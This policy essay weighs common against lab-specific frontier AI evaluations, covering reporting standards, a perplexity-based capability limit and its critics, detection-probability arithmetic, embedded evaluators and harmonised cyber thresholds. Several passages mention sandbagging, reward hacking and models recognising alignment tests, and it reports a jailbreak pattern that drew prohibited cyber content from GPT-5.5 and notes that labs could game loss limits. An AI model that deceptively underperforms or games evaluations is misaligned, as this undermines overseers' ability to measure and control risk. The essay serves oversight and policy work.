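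Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about tests at the same meeting, calling for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He also called for verification systems that would let states check commitments. The leaders of two rival labs therefore want broadly the same thing. In Xinhua's account, however, neither specified tasks, a harness or a threshold, and the labs' interests are more likely to conflict over those details.

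### What a common report would have to state

OpenAI's playbook of 29 May 2026 comes closer to a usable form. OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators but hopes it will inform national and international standards. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, the playbook recommends that an evaluation report detail six things.

An evaluator needs a different harness for each kind of claim about a model. To show a model's best performance, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user might build. To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the shared harnesses in advance. To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could manage. OpenAI concedes that a standard harness can understate a model's ability. In its simulated cyberattacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness preserved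 the relevant context as the interaction grew longer.

Readers need enough detail about a test's tasks to understand which skills or failures it covers. Anthropic's 2025 account of its private questions on biological weapons would not have met this requirement.

A model's name alone doesn't identify the system tested, so the report should also give its reasoning setting, tools and harness, and the safeguards that were active.

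**The budget** includes turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. When UK AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on its simulated attacks improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says that a result that is still rising should be reported as a lower bound, and suggests giving the expected cost per success where that applies. For example, if a model succeeded in only 5% of attempts and each attempt cost $50, an attacker would pay about $1,000 per success, which may be cheap for a serious intrusion.

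The evaluator should explain how the harness elicited the result and how closely the test matches the broader claim. UK AISI's experts found an attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that reused the pattern from one turn to the next. A test with simpler prompts could have understated the weakness.

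**Validity checks.** Evaluators should look for at least five problems and explain how any confirmed cases changed the score or its interpretation.

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | Too low |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers in training or finds them during the test | Too high |
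| Broken problems | Files are missing, the grading is wrong, or the task gives away its answer | Too low, or too high if the answer leaks |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does worse than it can | Too low |

A pass or fail result would sometimes leave out the most useful finding. Apollo Research, a safety lab, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Readers who see both results can judge how much the good behaviour proves.

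The six items would fill in many of the settings that *Evaluation Cards* found missing. They are weaker on interpretation because, unlike the STREAM checklist, they don't require a human baseline or a statement of which scores would have changed the conclusion. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole list without telling a regulator whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and allows evaluators to withhold details for security or confidentiality.

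### Public tests and advocates outside the labs

Taylor wants common tests as well as common reports. He argues that evaluation now happens mostly at the end of development, like testing a finished computer chip and learning only that it has failed. Chip makers also measure at each step, so they can find the fault in time to act. He wants CAISI to publish a set of frontier evaluations alongside the government's classified testing. Engineers working with the labs' own teams would build the set, starting with biological defence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, because NIST's consortium already has active communities in those fields. He thinks the 2023 effort lacked the money and access to put evaluators inside the labs.

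Publishing a test shows people what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this problem long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them because NIST developed them in the open. The comparison is only partly convincing. A good cipher remains secure when everyone knows how it works, because its key stays secret, but a model that has trained on the questions can score well without the ability they are meant to measure. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. CAISI could perhaps publish the methods, some examples and the results, and keep the live questions private.

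Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, so he has a commercial interest. Advocates without such an interest are easiest to find on incident reporting. At the UN meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), most of them at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, found no working criteria for when a country should take an incident to international partners, and derived eight from California's SB 53, the EU's rules and practice in other industries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, already has a form with 29 criteria, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

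Common evaluations also have independent support. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation lists a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" first among the six outcomes it wants from the UN's new dialogue. But it expects the six to take several years. This supports a common format, but suggests that the UN dialogue may not produce one soon.

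### A questionnaire that labs have already answered

One common format, a voluntary OECD questionnaire, has been in use since February 2025. The OECD built it around the 11 actions in a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. That code came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) gives the aim as the "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" and adds that leading AI developers informed the OECD's work.

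Few organisations took part at first. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies whose answers appeared in April 2025. The OECD analysed 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, counted 25 published reports by May 2026. Participants included large technology firms, small consultancies and educational institutions.

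In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about how it tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development. It described human and automated red-teaming, mentioned that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o, and linked to that model's system card. When asked whether it uses quantitative measures of risk, it named some kinds, such as how often outputs are flagged, but gave no values. It answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks.

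Answers like these let a reader compare some practices, such as which companies use outside testers or which standards bodies they work with. The OECD found some patterns across the 20 submissions, including that larger technology firms described more advanced evaluations. But answers as general as OpenAI's can't show which lab's model is more dangerous or which lab tested more thoroughly. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's own commentary, describes comparability as "sometimes limited", partly because the definition of advanced AI was broad enough to include very different organisations.

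The participants asked for structured answers, separate questions for different roles and a shared glossary. They also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because they thought ranking would punish honesty and put companies off. That objection complicates the case for a common format, because a regulator or customer who can compare reports can also rank them.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It is simpler and more structured, separates model developers from companies that build on or deploy models, and covers newer technology such as AI agents. These changes should make it easier to compare developers. But the OECD (2026) announced no requirement to give test scores or settings, and it designed the new version particularly for small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as a preparatory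 school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list at launch. Wider participation will probably do little for frontier safety if some of the leading labs stay out and the questions have to suit everyone else.

### Self-interest and empty answers

Critics can object that a lab that proposes a standard stands to gain from it. OpenAI's playbook suggests OpenAI's own harness, Codex, as one option for comparing coding agents from different companies. Codex is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may still have an advantage in software that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's plan for American regulation would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI couldn't block a release. The lab could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline.

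The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Taylor had already criticised a similar proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a lab-funded body, arguing that it would place measurement "inside the institutions being measured".

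OpenAI replies that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that independent experts and developers of both open and closed models should help write them. Lehane adds that industry standards would complement binding law and independent checks, and calls the present arrangement, in which labs largely set their own rules, a "fragmented system of private governance". A better reply is that people with nothing to sell, such as Bengio, want some of the same things. OpenAI's interest is a good reason to keep it from controlling the standard, but it doesn't make results that can't be compared any more useful. As one remedy, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

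The other objection is that a lab can complete a common form without revealing much, as the Hiroshima answers show. Advocates can reply that the questionnaire covered practices, so "we use red-teaming" was a complete answer. A form with fields for the token limit, the number of attempts and the share of refusals would be harder to answer in generalities, and a blank field would be easy to spot. Taylor's public tests would be stricter still, since each lab would have to produce a result.

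The reply works for facts that a lab can state in a number or a sentence. It works less well for judgements, such as whether the tester tried hard enough to elicit the model's best performance, because a lab can describe a weak effort in the right format. To check, an outsider would have to rerun the test or inspect the records. Companies may also be less willing to adopt a form voluntarily the more it reveals. The Hiroshima participants accepted a questionnaire about their practices but resisted ranking, so companies may adopt a more revealing form only if a law or a large customer requires it.

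## The case for letting each lab's evaluations differ

A law requiring every lab to run the same test would be riskier than one requiring every lab to fill in the same form, because a flaw in the test would affect every model, while a poor form would do limited harm. Most people who want evaluations to differ accept shared definitions and fuller reports, but object to letting a single test or number determine what every lab does.

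### Flexible methods for a young science

Researchers don't yet know which tests best predict real harm, so a standard written now might fix the wrong ones in place. NIST has so far left the choice open, and in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) it announced a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to produce a set of "events" and "tools". These test the system and produce data on "blocks", each related to something the organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital might build an assessment around errors in patient notes, and a bank around unfair loan decisions.

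NIST says "a flexible approach is needed" because people use AI in so many ways. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts NIST's draft method with "relying on one-size-fits-all tests".

This reason is weaker for frontier labs. The hospital and the bank need different tests because they use AI for different things, but two labs worried about the same biological weapon are asking the same question. An assessment built on an organisation's own objectives may also give too little weight to harm to outsiders. The draft supports a common method with different tasks more than it supports letting each lab design its evaluations entirely on its own.

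TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives whose members include many leading AI developers, had asked for this kind of flexibility a year earlier in comments on a previous NIST draft. It praised the agency for helping people design suitable tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods", and wanted room to adapt to new abilities and risks. Companies have an obvious interest in avoiding strict standards that they would have to follow.

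TechNet also distinguished assurance (checking that a system meets its stated requirements) from adversarial discovery (looking for unknown flaws). A common test suits assurance, since everyone already knows what to check. The case for variety is much stronger for discovery, because nobody can write a standard test for an unforeseen danger.

Even TechNet asked for a standard library of precisely defined metrics and a shared scale for the severity of flaws, similar to the one that security teams use for software. Companies would choose metrics from the library according to their needs. Results would be easier to compare when two companies chose the same metric, but each company could choose the one on which it did best.

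### How a shared test wears out

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning published in 2020, was for years a standard way to compare language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the result. MMLU measures knowledge rather than danger, but a fixed list of questions about virology or hacking would probably become outdated in the same way.

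Well-known tests go out of date faster because people discuss their questions in papers, code and forum posts, which then end up in training data even if no lab means to cheat. OpenAI suspected something similar was behind GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a test of known software flaws, so it wrote a private replacement.

A test can also lose its value when labs train their models to score well on it. If regulators, customers and investors all look at one score, a lab has a strong reason to train for that score, and the model may improve on the test more than on the ability it measures. With separate tests, a lab has less reason to train for any one score. It also has fewer chances to prepare its model for someone else's questions, provided it doesn't see them.

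Private tests also become less useful over time, however. METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to measure the limits of Claude Mythos 5, although METR is a single evaluator and controls its own tasks. A government institute could also keep a common test's questions secret and replace them regularly. The main advantage of a lab's own test is that the lab can replace it without asking anyone, whereas a formal standard is slow to revise.

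A fixed harness can also rank models in the wrong order, because different models work best with different tools and instructions. Suppose model A scores 40% in a shared harness and 45% in its best harness, while model B scores 30% and 60%. A regulator who saw only the shared-harness scores would think B less dangerous and might clear it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its playbook. A common rule could avoid the problem by requiring each tester to use the strongest harness it can build, but the results would be somewhat less comparable because testers differ in how hard they try.

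### OpenAI's proposal to measure every model by perplexity

In late 2026 two labs argued publicly about a common measure, using their own internal data. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's abilities on OpenAI's behalf, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

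A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and 0.70 means about 50%. Researchers also call this number pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

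Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. A measure based on perplexity could therefore be "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

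A general measure is a good answer to the worry that common tests share blind spots. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Labs could use a general measure to decide when to stop and look, even before anyone had written a test for the particular danger, but they couldn't use it to work out what to look for. When the figures came out, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

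The measurements OpenAI published were informative in themselves. They covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

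Log-perplexities can't be compared directly between labs whose models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72, so the second model looks much closer to a limit of 0.70. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for, which is true if everyone measures loss per character of the same text. But the labs would then need a shared text that none of them had trained on, and would have to keep it out of future training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is fine if the numbers can't be compared across labs at first, because how they change from one model to the next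 within a lab matters most.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

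| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. A safety limit has to be based on the most it can do.

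Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily game the limit. As the Chinese news site Ifeng summarises it in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. Labs normally want good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. Any shared measure of ability has this problem once a high score triggers a delay. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset.

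Third, a badly chosen common measure could make models more dangerous, as well as failing to detect the danger, because it could change how labs train them. If a limit applied only to pretraining, for example, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

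Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less if labs put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

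Perplexity can mislead even without reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. A model that is right more often can have higher perplexity if it is very confident when it is wrong.

These objections count against using a single number, but they only partly support letting labs differ, because the extra measures that Kaplan and Lorica favour could be common to every lab. Kaplan wants labs to track not only loss but also overall ability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

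The capability index also has weaknesses, since it depends on the benchmarks that go into it. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The gap between 137 and 149 might be trivial or enormous. Kaplan's comparison needs only a ranking to show that a limit on loss would stop the wrong model, but a ranking isn't enough to decide at what score a model becomes dangerous.

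In the same reply, Kaplan also warned about an older common measure, the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers have learned to do more with less computation, so a threshold that looked cautious when lawmakers chose it may now exclude some important models.

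### Six models with the same hidden danger

Kaplan found the gap in OpenAI's measure by scoring OpenAI's models on a second one. A simple calculation shows how much a second test helps, and when separate tests can do better than a common one even if each is worse on its own.

Suppose six labs each have a model with the same hidden danger. A common test detects it with probability 0.9. Because the test and the danger are the same everywhere, the test catches either all six models or none. Alternatively, each lab could use its own test, which detects the danger with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

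Separate tests miss three times as many models on average (6 × 0.3 = 1.8) as the common test (6 × 0.1 = 0.6). But the probability of missing all six models is about 0.0007 (0.3⁶) with separate tests, compared with 0.1 with the common test.

Which result matters more depends on whether a lab that finds a dangerous model warns the others. If it does, they can look for the same danger in their own models, and separate tests make it almost certain that at least one lab will give that warning. If labs keep their findings to themselves, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 88% with separate tests and 10% with a common test, so separate tests are much worse where a single dangerous release could cause a catastrophe.

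The labs can do better by exchanging the tests themselves. If they form two groups of three and every model takes all three of its group's tests, a model goes undetected only if all three tests miss it. The probability of that is 0.3³ = 0.027, so detection rises to 97.3%.

| Arrangement | A given model is caught | Expected misses out of six | At least one is missed | All six are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
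| One common test | 90% | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |
| One separate test per model | 70% | 1.8 | 88% | 0.07% |
| Three exchanged tests per model | 97.3% | 0.16 | 5.3% | 0.07% |

The exchange beats the common test in every column, even though each of its tests is worse. But it requires three times as much testing and produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, three would flag about 14%. A fair comparison would be with a common set of several different tests. Three independent tests, each with a detection rate of 0.9, would catch 99.9% of dangerous models if every lab used them. The benefit comes from giving each model several tests that fail for different reasons, whether a lab or a standards body wrote them.

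Independence is the weak assumption, because labs hire from the same small field, read the same papers and may overlook the same things. A simple approach is to assume that all the tests succeed or fail together with probability *r*, and are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two tests is then *r*. With one test per model, the tests miss all six models with probability 0.3*r* + 0.0007(1 − *r*). With three exchanged tests, they miss a given model with probability 0.3*r* + 0.027(1 − *r*).

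| Correlation *r* | All six missed, one test each | A given model caught, three exchanged tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.3 | 9.1% | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 83.7% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the separate tests about 40 times as likely to miss all six models. At about 0.27, three exchanged tests catch no more models than the single common test, and at about 0.33 the separate tests are as likely as the common one to miss all six. With one test each, the expected number of misses stays at 1.8 whatever the correlation. If labs' tests share many of their blind spots, variety therefore loses its main benefit while its drawback remains.

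Indirect evidence suggests that the correlation between real tests is well above zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the same virology test in 2025, so an error in its design could have affected all three. Their reports all failed to meet the same seven STREAM criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and most got close to zero on plans to look for dangers not yet identified, which varied evaluations are supposed to find.

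Other evidence suggests that tests don't all fail together. OpenAI's experts and the outside company Irregular got different results when they had Astra attack hardened targets. GPT-4.5 and o3 ranked in opposite orders on loss and on the capability index. None of this gives a value for *r*. Researchers could estimate it by planting known dangers in several models, having each lab run its own tests without knowing which models were affected, and counting how often the labs' tests missed the same danger.

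### Several evaluators inside each lab

Labs could also get several opinions on a model by admitting several outside evaluators. Leaders of frontier companies had called for embedding outside organisations, letting them work inside the company with access like its own staff's. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, set out conditions for such embedding in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

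The signatories want every frontier company to embed "multiple evaluation organizations across a range of priority risk areas". Companies should allow and encourage these organisations to explain where they disagree with each other and with company staff. A regulator who saw two evaluators disagree about a model would learn that the evidence was uncertain, which a single agreed score could hide.

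Disagreement is of little use if the company can suppress it, so the letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, be able to speak directly to the board, and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. A company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.

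The signatories want methods and conclusions to vary, but they say these conditions should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". They point to an existing standard for the terms of an evaluation, AEF-1, and list METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce among its early users. Common access terms leave evaluators free to choose their tests, so they avoid most of the objections to a common test. They also make disagreements easier to interpret, because unequal access can't be the reason two evaluators get different results.

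Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organisations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes their tasks, which include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring measures such as the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. But if all the evaluators monitor measures that Anthropic chose, they may share its blind spots. They would be more independent if each could also add its own tests. Published disagreements would then give a first indication of how much their errors overlap, though a danger that every evaluator missed would produce no disagreement.

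## The case for common reporting with different tests

Readers can learn from a disagreement between two evaluators about a model only if they can see what each one did. Under the middle position, every lab and outside tester would therefore report the same kinds of facts and score answers by the same rules, but each would choose its own tasks and its own way of eliciting a model's best performance.

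Scoring needs common rules because the same model can get different results under different rules. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task. It would score about 20% at a lab that reports the average over all attempts, but about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) at a lab that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both figures are correct, but if the two labs reported them for equally capable models, a reader would think the second model far more dangerous. Elicitation is harder to standardise because a fixed harness can rank models in the wrong order.

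### The Network's guidance on automated tests

The ten government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. AISI announced the guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) and said it hoped the guidance would make evaluations easier to compare.

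An evaluator who follows the guidance first states why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then look for a benchmark that measures it, read some of the questions where possible, and check that the test is not so easy or so hard that the models all score about the same. Next they decide on the procedure, including the prompts, settings and scoring.

The Network says that grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders for every model. It says that how strictly evaluators should standardise the prompts and settings used to get a model's answers depends on what they want to learn.

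Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 50 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Model A reasons before it starts its reply. Model B does much better if it can write out its working in the reply. The evaluator asks for only a letter in one prompt and invites the model to work through the problem first in another.

| Correct answers out of 50 | "Letter only" prompt | "Show your working" prompt |
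|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31 | 32 |
| Model B | 20 | 35 |

With the first prompt, A leads by 11 questions. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B leads by three. An evaluator who wants to know whether B could help someone with dangerous laboratory work should report 35 for B, because that person can also ask B to show its working. But if a company plans to use one of the models in software that accepts only a letter, the evaluator should report 20 for B. The answer key must stay the same either way. If the evaluator gave B half marks for good working that ended in the wrong letter, and A had no chance to earn them, part of B's lead would come from the grading.

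With free elicitation, an evaluator who tries dozens of prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator shouldn't look at the final set while tuning. In the example, the 50 questions might be the final set from a total of 200, with four used for experiments and 146 for tuning.

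The split makes the final score less precise. B's score of 35 out of 50 is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%, so its three-question lead could easily be due to chance. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of questions could use a smaller share for tuning.

Most of the remaining advice concerns what to record. Like OpenAI's playbook, the guidance recommends recording the exact model, its settings, the number of attempts and the active safeguards. Evaluators should also keep full logs and note which prompts they tried and discarded. They should name the company hosting the model, since it can affect performance by, for example, compressing the model or limiting how much text it can read. They should compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large gap. They should also report any output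 in which the model refers to being tested, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### The evaluations it leaves out

The Network excludes several kinds of evaluation on which frontier labs depend.

| Left out | What it measures | Where frontier labs need it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic evaluations | Performance over many steps with tools | Cyberattacks and automated AI research |
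| Safeguard testing | Whether an attacker can get past the protections | Releasing a model that has crossed a threshold |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Misalignment |
| Human uplift studies | How much better people do with the model than without it | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Expert capability assessment | Professional-level work that only specialists can judge | Attacks on real, hardened software |

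The guidance leaves out most frontier safety testing. It mostly covers tests of ability in which a model answers questions, and it excludes all tests of dangerous behaviour and of safeguards. In OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, it would probably cover the 60 questions on laboratory knowledge, but it would not cover the main evidence on cyberattacks, which came from the software-exploitation benchmarks, the attack on a browser and Irregular's challenges.

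The Network notes that many of its practices also suit agents, and it refers evaluators to more detailed guidance elsewhere. It plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. The United States has begun work on another of the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments until 22 February on a first draft about measuring uplift. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

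The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a score of 70% means a lab should delay a release.

### Where the guidance came from

Much of the guidance began as American work. In December 2025, CAISI hosted Network members and companies in San Diego to seek agreement on automated tests. On 30 January 2026, it released its own draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

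Two weeks later the Network published eight points of consensus, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should start from a clear objective and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. They should match elicitation to whether they want to estimate a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their results, design tests that reflect real conditions, and consider different languages and cultures. They should report each evaluation separately and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

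The members agreed that report templates help, but those who met in San Diego couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be. That is the main practical question for common reporting with different tests, because a stricter template makes reports easier to compare but fits fewer kinds of test.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the agreement as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. The Network's July guidance also drew on AI 800-2 for its three design principles: comparability, realistic test conditions and control of costs. The agreement of ten governments is therefore weaker evidence for these practices than ten independent judgements would be. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, but the July guidance still cited it as an initial public draft, so the members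 were building on a text that NIST could still change.

### A common floor for the labs' thresholds

Labs that run different tests still need to agree on when a result is serious enough to act on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, based on the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

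They start from a coordination problem that advocates of a common format also raise. If outsiders can't compare or check the labs' thresholds, a lab can release models quickly and still claim to be as careful as its rivals. A stricter lab's precautions also protect people less, because its rivals' models may cause the harm anyway. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that mitigation works for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

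The proposed remedy is a common level of danger at which every lab must act, and a shared way of measuring it. Any lab may set itself a stricter threshold.

#### Cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues first compare the three labs' wording. In spring 2026, OpenAI's thresholds described what a model could do, Google DeepMind's described how much extra harm it would cause, and Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" level, the one below "Critical", without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

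To put these on one scale, they estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate how much harm AI adds to what would have happened without it, then adjust the total for how the lab releases the model. Public access counts as 1, and a model whose weights anyone can download counts as 2 because users can remove its safeguards.

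The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies starts with an assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. The assumed effect of a model like Claude Mythos Preview is 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the total for a publicly available model is $67.9 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring that total below $1 billion.

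Anterola and colleagues present most of these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and the results are fragile. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack. When they instead multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%. The total also depends little on the model's ability in that simulation. A model that never completed it would still account for about $50 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks.

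Instead of basing the floor on these sums, they propose that a lab must strengthen its safeguards once its model can sometimes complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The tester would use a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts set in advance. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in the later of two AISI evaluations. Under the proposed floor, both labs would have had to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for its model to cross.

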